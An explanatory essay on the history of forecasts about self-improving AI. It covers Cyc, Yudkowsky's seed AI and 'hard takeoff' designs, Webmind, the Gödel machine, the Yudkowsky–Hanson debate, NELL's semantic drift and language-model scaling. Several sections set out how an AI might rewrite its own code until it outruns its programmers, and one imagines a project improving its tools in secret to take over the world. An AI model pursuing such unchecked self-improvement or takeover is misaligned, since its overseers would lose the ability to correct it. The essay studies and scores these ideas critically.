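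Both points proved sound. About three years later, Lenat's team moved Cyc from frames to logic and had to re-enter much of its knowledge. Lenat presented the project's willingness to replace even its foundations when they got in the way as a strength. The change made Cyc better at combining facts, but it also shows that entering more facts was not enough. In 1987, he and Feigenbaum had proposed that intelligence required only control structures that researchers already knew. By the mid-2000s, Cyc used more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because its general method was too slow.

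Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, tested Cyc for about two and a half hours in 1994. (Hiltzik's date of 1984 cannot be right, because the project had barely begun then.) Pratt was impressed when Cyc found inconsistencies between databases. But it had trouble answering questions such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", and seemed to get lost searching for the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he said later. He also found that its knowledge base included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not that people die without food.

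Cycorp's programmers told Pratt that they had fixed the problem with searching. Pratt concluded more broadly that researchers should work on improving how machines reason instead of giving them more facts. Lenat dismissed this as "physics envy", the wish for an equation of thought short enough to print on a T-shirt. Until someone found one, he said, his way was the only way to teach a computer common sense. Pratt's visit was short, and Cyc had three times as many assertions by 2002, so his examples soon became a poor guide to what it contained. They are better evidence of its state in 1994, the year for which Lenat had forecast the crossover. Cyc had trouble retrieving its own facts then, so it was not ready to learn mostly by itself.

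Some former employees have posted anonymous, unverified accounts of the later company online. These are informative because they are not simply hostile. One employee praised his colleagues and their advances in automated reasoning, and said that some customers found Cyc extremely valuable. He also said that programmers often wrote special procedures to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general knowledge, and that nobody corrected Lenat because a demonstration was due the next day. If this was common, Lenat had a distorted view of what Cyc could do, and his optimism in later years is weak evidence that Cyc was close to learning independently. The employee left partly because he had come to doubt that adding knowledge would ever produce general intelligence.

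### Why the crossover did not come

In 2023 Lenat and Marcus argued that large language models are untrustworthy because they cannot reliably reason through many steps or show how they reached an answer, whereas Cyc can do both. They acknowledged that these models often understood ordinary language better than Cyc, and hoped that a language model could translate text into Cyc's logic. They wrote that people still checked each new assertion in Cyc by hand, to make sure it was generally true and in the right context.

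This reversed the original plan. Lenat had expected a large base of common knowledge to make reading possible, and had dismissed a neural network learning language from scratch as a hope for a free lunch. He now had the knowledge base but wanted a neural network to do the reading.

Money may be part of the reason. Cycorp depended on contracts, and Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. A team free to work only on reading might have got further. Cyc might also have needed 100 million assertions, or a billion, but the forecast becomes impossible to refute if the required number can always be raised. The record also does not suggest that reading was improving quickly as the knowledge base grew. Cyc's owners still described reading as the missing piece when Cyc was about 20 times as large as in 2002.

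More likely, Lenat misjudged what reading requires. Knowing about kettles does help with the sentence about Mary, and he was right that a reader without such knowledge will make mistakes. But the knowledge is of little use until something connects the many ways of phrasing a sentence to the right facts, and Cyc's staff had to write much of that connection by hand too. Language models later acquired both the knowledge and the connection from text, without a knowledge base like Cyc's.

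## Seed AI projects and the debate about them

Lenat concluded from Eurisko's failure that a program needs more knowledge before it can keep improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, thought it needed to understand its own code. In September 1998, when he was 18, Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long, half-finished design for a seed AI, a program that can grow from modest beginnings by understanding and rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI.

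### How a seed AI would take off

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the process with three quantities. Power is the computing power the program can use, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that power. Intelligence includes the ability to improve code, which closes the loop:

1. The program uses its intelligence to make its code more efficient.
2. On the same hardware, the more efficient code makes the program more intelligent.
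3. The program returns to step 1 and finds improvements that it could not see before.

If the gains shrink too fast, the program gets stuck at a bottleneck. Yudkowsky's "Transcend Point" is the level at which each gain leads to another at least as large, which means a growth factor of 1 or more.

Yudkowsky expected the program to reach this point when it understood how its own parts worked together. It could then design new abilities, whereas before it could only speed up existing code and would run out of ways to do so. Eurisko had never been able to program itself for a new field, so he took it as a precedent for a bottleneck at this stage. He also claimed that this would be the last bottleneck, but called that "just a guess".

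He also argued that the rise would be sudden. The first seed AI might be so inefficient that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could immediately use the other 99%. But if human programmers had written efficient code from the start, there would be no such reserve, and the program might stay at a human level for years until faster computers arrived.

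By 2002 Yudkowsky was distinguishing weak self-improvement, in which a fixed process adds to a growing store, as when human brains accumulate culture, from the strong kind, in which the additions also improve the process. He warned that strong self-improvement was no shortcut to AI, since an unintelligent program cannot redesign itself. Programmers would have to build a fairly general intelligence first, and they would do most of the improving for a long time. He described four stages of this shared work:

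| Stage | What the program contributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | No more than an ordinary compiler, which translates code for the machine and speeds it up |
| 2 | Improvements to a few components, small beside the programmers' work |
| 3 | A significant part of the work, while progress still depends on the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | The same kinds of improvement as the programmers make, though they are better at it |

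Progress after stage 4 depends on whether each improvement reveals enough new ones. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, and admitted that nobody knew where open-ended improvement would start or how fast it would go. He therefore described a threshold but didn't predict when anyone would reach it.

### A date that moved closer

Yudkowsky gave a date anyway, and over the years he moved it earlier, whereas Good had moved his later. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a calculation Yudkowsky made in 1996, which pointed to 2021. In January 2001 a reader on a mailing list recalled that he had named 2035, then 2025 and now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. In the best-known version of the forecast, which Garfinkel (2022) quotes in *On Deference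 and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, his team's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

His main reason for the earlier date was his own progress. He had once imagined the whole world pooling its computers and expertise to build a seed AI, but now he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs a huge number of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip can do in sequence.

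Both reasons depended on a design nobody had tested. The next day Yudkowsky answered another reader, Samantha Atkins, who had asked where she could find the plans for development, funding and staff.

The range makes the forecast easier to score than a single year would. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it at both ends until anything earlier or later seemed unlikely. The forecast failed even with the wider range, because neither his team nor anyone else had built such a program by the end of 2020.

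### Flare and the design papers

In 1999 Yudkowsky planned to release an AI design to the public and let an industry grow up around it, because he thought no single project could afford to build a mind. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that someone would otherwise destroy humanity with nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom. Soon after he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, he decided that a small private team might be enough. He credited this change to a better understanding of seed AI.

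*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the steps for building a seed AI. The team would first get the parts of a mind working separately, then have them produce one thought that the programmers had planned. Later the program would have to form the idea of "three" for itself after dealing with three billiard balls. Rules that improved other rules, as in Eurisko, would run in the background throughout. Once the program could rewrite itself in machine code, the remaining work would be more like teaching than programming. A "hard takeoff" would begin when the program's self-improvement no longer needed significant human help, and would not stop until it was well past human intelligence. This threshold is unusually clear, but the earlier milestones were modest, and Yudkowsky guessed that the program would be quite far along before it could learn noughts and crosses.

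The Singularity Institute also started work on Flare, a programming language for the project. Its *Goals of Flare* (2001) has a foreword entitled "Earth needs Flare" and promises solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Flare stored programs as labelled elements, and a person or another program could attach notes to them. One note might state that a function must not alter anything outside itself, and another might contain a set of tests. An AI could then change the function, check that it still obeyed the rule and measure whether it ran better.

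This would have been a good verifier for small changes to code, but it would not have shown whether a change made the AI more intelligent. The Singularity Institute estimated that at least nine-tenths of the work on self-improving AI had very little to do with programming languages. Flare was still at the design stage when KurzweilAI reported its launch in July 2001 (*XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*). The Institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August, and expected to need Python for its AI prototype because Flare would not be ready.

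The Institute never built a seed AI, in Flare or any other language. It turned to the problem of making advanced AI safe, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forecast therefore failed, but nobody tested the mechanism, because there was never a program whose growth factor they could measure.

Yudkowsky was 21 when he made the forecast. He has since asked readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

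### Webmind

Webmind, a New York company, got much further with its code. The mathematician Ben Goertzel and five co-founders received their first funding in early 1998 to build a thinking machine that would read the internet and add to it. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil.

Goertzel thought of a mind as a large population of small programs that recognise patterns in one another and create new programs. In his design, one group of programs found loose associations between ideas, which guided a second group that reasoned. A process modelled on evolution proposed new concepts, and the reasoning programs evaluated them. His team first tried to have the system learn language from patterns in texts. This did not work well, so they added rules written by linguists. They then planned to teach a "Baby Webmind" through experience in a world of computer files, much as Turing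 had proposed to educate a child machine. The system might understand moving house, for example, by comparing it to moving a file between directories.

In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) expected a first version 18 to 24 months after new funding arrived. He predicted that a couple of years later the program would reach the last stage, improving its own code, and that its intelligence would grow exponentially. If the funding had come immediately, his timeline would have put this at about 2005.

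Webmind had already closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel (2001) describes why in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. After eight months of negotiations, a media company withdrew an investment that Webmind was counting on. Part of a replacement deal then fell through as technology shares collapsed. Goertzel believed the company would have survived if the first investor had stayed.

Webmind closed when it did for financial reasons, but its program was also in trouble. In 1999 the team thought the program was almost finished, but then had to rewrite the core from scratch. At the end of 2000 they again thought it was almost finished, but the version they completed in early 2001 ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and the team could not run enough experiments to find good values for them. One engineer then rewrote the most important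 parts of the 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines, which Goertzel hoped would make it fast enough.

Goertzel later wished he had raised enough money for five years, which would have lasted from early 1998 to early 2003. On his April 2001 schedule, the first version would have been ready between October 2002 and April 2003, with self-improvement still about two years away. He pursued similar ideas for much longer in two later projects, Novamente and OpenCog, but neither led to a program that took over its own improvement. More money would have given Webmind a test it never had, but these later projects make it doubtful that the result would have matched his prediction.

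### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no reliable way to check changes to itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change will help.

The machine starts with some program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings and the reward it is trying to earn. The search looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

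u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

where u is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. When it finds such a proof, it runs the new code. This code may replace any part of the machine, including the search for proofs.

The right-hand side makes the test very demanding because u(keep searching) includes the value of the chance that the machine, if it keeps its old code, will find a better change later. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that, if the axioms are true, every change the machine makes is the best choice open to it, so it cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

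The same requirement kept the machine from being built. If a change would double the speed of a sorting routine, proving that the new routine sorts correctly is feasible. But the machine must also prove that switching now will bring more reward over its lifetime than waiting would, whatever it did afterwards. For a change to a neural network that recognises photographs, the axioms would also have to specify how likely each kind of photograph is to appear. Some useful changes cannot be proved useful at all, because of the theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that gave the machine its name, so the machine does not make them.

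A perfect verifier rejects every false improvement, but the growth factor is still close to zero if almost no proposed changes pass. Schmidhuber's guarantee for the Gödel machine holds even if the machine searches forever and never changes itself. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced the proofs with tests.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. By then neither expected a seed AI within a few years. They disagreed about whether one project could improve its AI quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind.

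Yudkowsky thought it could. He summed up his usual picture as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to published research and writes a program able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel lists the main reasons Yudkowsky gave:

- The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind cannot be very large.
- The brain does not look very complicated beside a computer's operating system.
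- Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but do no science at all, which suggests that a small change in architecture can have an enormous effect.
- Natural selection is a simple process without any foresight, and it still produced human intelligence.

Hanson replied that tools have often helped people make better tools, and that sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually run out. He counted no more than three in human history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked his readers to imagine a company that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over the world, and to consider what evidence would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to become better at building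 them. The tools were impressive, but other people copied them and the team never pulled ahead of the world. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it, so the cycle of self-improvement was never complete.

Hanson also explained the gap between people and chimpanzees differently. He thought people surpass chimpanzees mainly because they can share what they learn, and each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. He called this knowledge "content", and expected AI to improve as many organisations slowly accumulated and traded it.

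Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from Lenat's programs. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko was more truly recursive than anything before it because it could change even the rules that changed its rules. In his view, it stalled because it made these changes almost blindly, without the insight that lets a person skip most of the bad options, and a program with that insight might not stall. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded that architecture matters less than knowledge. He thought anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take that conclusion seriously. He praised the size and range of Cyc's knowledge base and expected serious AI projects to import it.

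Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew very little. He proposed replacing every English word in such a program with a meaningless code and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well. Cyc could still derive one string of codes from others, but nothing would connect those codes to water or kettles. This criticism has held up better than Hanson's praise, because Cyc had trouble with reading and the AI systems that later succeeded did not import its knowledge.

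### Scoring the debate

Neither man predicted large-scale deep learning, though each was right about some parts of it. This method, which trains very large neural networks with many layers, has since produced the most capable AI systems.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does progress need most? | A few deep insights, and little computing power | Content, computing power and many small innovations | Vast amounts of data and computing power, with a few influential ideas | Hanson |
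| How does AI acquire knowledge? | A good architecture learns it | People and organisations build it up piece by piece | General learning methods extract it from what people have written | Both in part |
| How general is the design? | One design works in many fields | Broad ability takes many specialised tools | Similar networks handle language, code and images | Yudkowsky |
| Who is ahead? | One small team, by a wide margin | Many organisations, close together | Several large companies, close together | Hanson |
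| Which route comes first? | Programs that people write | Computer copies of human brains | Trained networks | Neither |
| How fast is progress once AI can redesign itself? | Explosive, within one project | Much faster than today, across the whole economy | Not yet known | Open |

Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, sides mostly with Hanson. He stresses that Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the world until a small program suddenly transformed it. When asked how large the jump might be, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week, once the AI had developed nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks such an extreme claim needed much better support than facts about genomes and chimpanzees.

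Yudkowsky has argued that events supported his view. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned the board game Go from the rules and games against itself, without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The design was simple and general and needed no content from people, so Yudkowsky concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. Hanson replied that success at one game is weak evidence of how many different tools a broad intelligence would need.

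Language models have since weakened both arguments. One design can acquire a very wide range of abilities, which Hanson doubted. But the models learned those abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, and the companies that train them need far more resources than a small project would have. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human content because the rules of Go determine who won each game, and few other subjects have such a reliable way to check results.

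The last row of the table is the only one strictly about a threshold, and the debate did not settle it. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Large training budgets are evidence of what it takes to build a capable AI, but weaker evidence of how much such an AI could then improve its own design.

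### How much the bad forecasts prove

Garfinkel wrote his essay to persuade people not to defer to Yudkowsky in particular when they estimate the risk from AI. He calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a balanced list would make Yudkowsky look better. He considers the forecast of a seed AI by about 2010 a clear failure, along with a 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. In the other examples, including the 2008 debate, he thinks Yudkowsky was too confident, though readers may disagree.

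A list of selected failures cannot show how often someone is wrong, or whether Yudkowsky did worse than other AI forecasters at the time. Hanson, for example, expected copies of human brains to come first. But Garfinkel's main claim is only that Yudkowsky's record is mixed at best, and a few serious failures are enough to support that.

Another objection is that both clear failures date from when Yudkowsky was about 20, and that he has disavowed his work from those years. Garfinkel answers that 20 is not so young, and that Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about these subjects. He also notes that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly discusses his failure to see how hard it would be to make a seed AI safe, and says much less about why he believed his small team could build one. Yudkowsky still held that belief after the work he disavowed. In an essay for prospective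 programmers that was online by 2005, he expected to build one with a few brilliant people, using a newer and deeper theory.

The 2008 debate is fairer evidence of his judgement, because he was 29 by then and still defends his side. The score here also depends more on which questions one counts than it does in any other case.

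## Systems built to learn by reading

Like Lenat, Edward Feigenbaum wanted a program to fill its own knowledge base by reading. The two had worked out the plan for Cyc's learning in 1987, and in 2003 Feigenbaum turned the goal into a public challenge. Several American groups were soon working on it. One of them, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran its program for more than eight years and repeatedly checked what it had learned, which nobody had done for Eurisko or Cyc.

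### Feigenbaum's challenge

Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, proposed that people encode a beginner's knowledge of one field by hand from an elementary textbook. A program would then read more advanced texts and add what it learned to this knowledge base. People could answer its questions and correct its misunderstandings, but they could contribute no more than 10% of the knowledge base. In the final test, the program would compete with members of the US National Academies in three fields. In each field, another member would act as judge and question both the program and the human. The program would pass if the judge in one of the fields could not reliably tell them apart.

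Feigenbaum expected a program that reached this point to keep teaching itself by reading new research, with even less help. The 10% limit means a growth factor of about 0.9, so a program could meet it and still stop growing once the help stopped.

He also described a larger version, in which web page owners would label the contents of their pages in a form that programs could reason with. He wrote that "we will know within the next decade" whether this would work. Many owners did later label prices and opening hours for search engines, but these labels fell far short of the expert knowledge his exam required.

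### Machine reading

Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington wanted to extract facts from text without hand-labelled examples. In a talk on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, Etzioni listed Cyc, online games and volunteers as possible sources of knowledge, each with a question mark, and concluded that acquisition had to be automatic. Earlier extraction programs needed new rules or hand-labelled examples for every relation, so the work grew in proportion to the number of relations. *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, 2007) presented a program that needed neither. It processed 9 million web pages and extracted 11 million statements that it rated as highly probable. However, it made only one pass and did not use what it had extracted to extract more.

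Other researchers wanted programs to use what they learned from reading to learn more. The University of Texas at Austin's *Learning by Reading* project suggested that a program might start with general knowledge and a set of relevant texts and "bootstrap itself" to expertise. A grant listed on Grantome promised "recursive" learning, in which each new relation would help the program find others.

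In 2009 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a Machine Reading Program with similar aims. Strassel, Adams and colleagues wrote in *The DARPA Machine Reading Program* (2010) that machines would learn to read from a few examples, with little human intervention, and then read to learn whatever a task required. The contracts included $29.7 million for BBN Technologies and $23.7 million for IBM, according to Defense Industry Daily. SAIC received $13 million to support and evaluate the work over five years, according to Washington Technology's *SAIC to support DARPA's Machine Reading Program* (2009). Israel, who led one of the three teams, wrote in *Machine Reading* (2015) that the programme lasted only three years. Agencies end programmes early for many reasons, so this alone is weak evidence about the idea. NELL, which received some of the DARPA money, provides much better evidence.

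### How NELL worked

Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, in January 2010. Each day, NELL was meant to extract more facts from the web and learn to extract them better than the day before.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, described the first version. The team gave it 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each. For reading matter it had 2 billion sentences from the web, and it could also search for further pages. It looked for new facts in four ways:

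- A pattern learner collected phrases that often surround known examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities.
- A list reader looked for web pages that listed several known examples together, and took the other items on the list.
- A word-form classifier learned from the words themselves, for instance that a name ending in "college" probably belongs to a university.
- A rule learner inferred facts from other facts. If an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, the athlete probably plays in that league.

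NELL then repeated three steps:

1. The extractors propose new facts, each with a probability.
2. A program called the integrator accepts a proposal if one extractor gives it a probability above 0.9, or if several extractors propose it. It rejects proposals that break certain rules, such as one that an athlete cannot also be a city.
3. The extractors retrain on the enlarged knowledge base, treating the accepted facts, which the team called beliefs, as further examples.

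The pattern learner gave each phrase a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted patterns the phrase appears in. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so four were enough without support from another extractor.

NELL verified its beliefs mostly by checking whether its own components agreed. If two extractors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both make the same error at most 1% of the time. The team therefore chose extractors that used different kinds of evidence, and at least two extractors supported more than half of NELL's beliefs.

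### The first 67 days

NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs. People helped only by spending a few minutes checking each batch of proposed rules, and they approved 92% of the rules. Judges then checked a random sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last two columns below are estimated by applying the judges' percentages for each third to all the beliefs from that third.

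| Rounds | New beliefs | Correct in sample | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 88,502 | 90% | 79,700 | 8,900 |
| 23 to 44 | 77,835 | 71% | 55,300 | 22,600 |
| 45 to 66 | 76,116 | 57% | 43,400 | 32,700 |

Overall, about 74% of the beliefs were correct. Each percentage came from a sample of 100 and could be off by as much as ten points, but the fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be chance. The number of new beliefs hardly changed after the first third, so anyone who only counted them would have thought NELL was learning steadily.

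In some categories the count was even more misleading. NELL listed 552 new entries as card games in the second third and 2,472 in the last, but none of the 25 that the judges checked from the last third was a card game. NELL had been reading casino spam, and these entries included "deposit casino bonuses free online list". For record labels, by contrast, every sampled belief was correct in all three thirds.

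Carlson and colleagues gave two reasons for the overall decline. NELL found the easy facts first, so later ones needed better extractors, and its mistakes also taught it to make more mistakes. The figures don't show how much each contributed. After the first third, about 10% of the new beliefs NELL was training on were wrong, compared with 29% of those it added next. Its error rate therefore rose above that of its training data, though harder facts could account for some of the difference.

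### How cookies became baked goods

The second reason is an example of semantic drift, in which a program that learns from its own conclusions gradually changes what a category means. Carlson and colleagues traced one case:

1. NELL correctly believes that cookies are baked goods.
2. Many web pages discuss whether cookies "are enabled in" a browser, so the pattern learner takes "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good.
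3. This pattern leads it to propose "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on people's computers.
4. The word-form classifier has learned that phrases ending in "cookies" refer to baked goods, so it agrees.
5. With two extractors in favour, the integrator accepts the belief. The first version never removed a belief, so this one stays in the training data.

The error then spread beyond things called cookies. Because people write about deleting both their internet cookies and their files, NELL later classified computer files as baked goods too.

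Agreement between the two extractors was not a reliable check here because their errors were not independent. One extractor looked at the surrounding words and the other at the phrase itself, but both had learned from the same ambiguous word. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) described the general difficulty. A learner on its own can check whether its beliefs are consistent with one another and with what it reads, but beliefs can also be consistent because they are wrong in the same way.

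### Five minutes per category

The team let NELL run largely alone for about six months. By then, according to the project's own account, reproduced by History of Information, it had about a third of a million beliefs, an estimated 71% of them correct. In about three-quarters of its categories and relations, 90% to 99% of beliefs were correct, but in many of the others only 25% to 60% were.

In June 2010 people began reviewing the knowledge base every few weeks. They spent about five minutes on each category or relation and marked the most blatant errors, which NELL then used in training. At that rate, reviewing 300 categories and relations would take 25 hours, which is very little for a knowledge base of that size. A spot check in July found that about 87% of NELL's beliefs were correct. However, some of the improvement may have come simply from removing the errors people had found, and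 the spot check could not show how long the improvement would last without further reviews.

### NELL's later years

By July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 rounds and held about 117 million beliefs, a widely quoted total that includes all the candidates still under consideration. NELL assigned high confidence to only 3.81 million of them, or about 3%, by roughly the standard the first version used to accept a belief.

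Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether NELL was getting better at reading. They took versions of its knowledge base from 12 points between 2010 and 2016, trained the extractors on each one, and checked about 11,000 of the resulting beliefs by hand. They scored each version by mean average precision, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top of a ranked list. If the correct answers in a list are first and third, for example, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017) reports that NELL's score rose from 0.30 to 0.55.

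This is good evidence that NELL's reading improved, and over a much longer period than in any earlier project of this kind. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from NELL itself. People sent it 85,088 corrections in its first 802 rounds, though they sent fewer as time went on. The team also added extractors, more than doubled NELL's collection of web pages and introduced each new type of learning task by hand. The number of NELL's high-confidence beliefs rose from about 350,000 in late 2012 to almost 4 million five years later. But the team was adding extractors during those years, so the faster growth does not show that the growth factor was above 1.

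NELL could extend its own list of relations to some degree. It looked for pairs of categories that writers often mention together and suggested relations between them. People filtered these suggestions, and NELL added 62 of them, such as which clothes go with which. A newer method proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as possible relations, far more than NELL's hardware and software could handle.

NELL also ran out of things to find, as AM had. It found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds, but kept looking and did not detect that it had gone a year without finding any useful new ones. Its search for more planets turned up "counter earth", and the emotions it listed later included "cavilingness". Mitchell and colleagues thought that adding facts naturally gets harder, because NELL relied on many pages repeating the same fact and had already found the most repeated ones.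 They also warned that progress might stop until someone changed the parts of the program that NELL could not change itself, such as the procedure for recognising noun phrases.

Mitchell told Evans in 2010, in *A computer learns the hard way*, that the team had "absolutely no intention" of stopping NELL. But a major research contract ended in April 2017, and the latest facts on NELL's website date from September 2018. Users asked on the project's Google Groups forum in February and March 2019 why the server was down, and no reply appears there. NELL always needed its team, and it seems to have stopped when the team moved on.

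### Learning by predicting the next word

By 2018, Mitchell and colleagues were proposing to use neural networks far more widely in NELL. That year, researchers elsewhere showed that networks trained only to predict words in ordinary text learned much that was useful for other tasks. Developers of large language models then applied this method to much more text.

If a story says that Mary burned her tongue because the tea was too hot, the network receives the text through "too" and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it assigns "hot" a probability p, its error, or loss, is −ln p. At p = 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at p = 0.9 it is about 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over billions or trillions of words. Nobody programs in the fact that hot tea burns tongues, but encoding it in the weights helps the network predict "hot".

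The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples. Training on human writing also avoids the main cause of NELL's drift, because the network's earlier guesses do not become its training data. The network does learn people's mistakes, and the protection against drift weakens when developers train a model on model-written text.

In 2003, Feigenbaum complained that machine learning was moving towards statistics, which he thought had done almost nothing for building large knowledge bases. Statistical learning turned out to be the way to get a program to learn by reading, although language models do not build the kind of knowledge base he meant.

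### What this means for Lenat's forecast

Lenat's claim that knowledge makes learning easier has held up well. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder found that a network first trained to predict text could do as well with 100 labelled examples as a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times more. NELL's team also found support for Lenat's more specific claim that background facts help a program read. A neural network that used NELL's knowledge base beat the previous best results on a standard test of finding people, places and events in text.

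Lenat was wrong that a system must have common knowledge before it can read, because a language model starts with random weights and picks up common knowledge and the ability to read at the same time.

The crossover is harder to score. If the test is whether a machine can acquire common knowledge from text more cheaply than people can type it in, language models have passed it. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also expected reading to speed up as knowledge accumulated. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured something closer to the opposite in 2020. When a model was large enough to make use of the text, its loss was roughly proportional to

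D^(−0.095)

where D is the amount of training text. Doubling the text multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.94, so each 6% reduction takes twice as much text as the one before. Part of the loss remains however much a model knows, because people's choice of words is never fully predictable, and a small reduction can bring a large gain in ability. Even so, a model that has read more needs more text for the next improvement of the same size, and someone has to supply it.

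### The supply of human text

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, which is 120 times as many.

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for poor quality and repeated use of the same text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. Qwen3's training set was about an eighth of the central estimate, so three more doublings in size would reach it.

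Running out of public human-written text would remove what made language models so different from NELL, a huge supply of new examples that did not depend on the learner's own judgement. It would not stop progress, since developers can also use images, private documents and model-written text.

### Learning after release

Engineers still decide when a language model learns, and its weights usually stay fixed while customers use it. A model can use a document that someone gives it, search the web or consult notes from earlier conversations. These sources can make it more useful, but they don't change its weights, so the model itself gets no better at learning from the next document.

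Continuing the training also tends to overwrite old knowledge with new. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they let training change all the weights, and by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. When they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported another way to reduce forgetting. They trained a model to respond the way it did when shown a worked example, but without showing it the example. In their tests, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

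Some companies already update models using data from their users. In September 2025 the software company Cursor described how it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accepted. It released new versions several times a day, and each round took about two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. The model does learn after release, but it relies on millions of human decisions a day to verify its suggestions, and Cursor's engineers chose both the task and the reward.

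## Experiments in which systems train or rewrite themselves

Cursor's model needs programmers to accept or reject its suggestions. If a program checks the output instead, researchers can let a learning system run unattended and measure how much it improves in each round. This approach had its first striking success in board games in 2017.

### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky used as evidence against Hanson, combined a neural network with a search. The network looked at a position and estimated how promising each move was and who would win, and the search used these estimates to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the loop:

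1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. The rules of Go determine who has won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search preferred and to the actual winner.
4. The better network makes the search stronger, and the program returns to step 1.

The loop works because the search plays much better than the network alone, so the network always has something to learn from it. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

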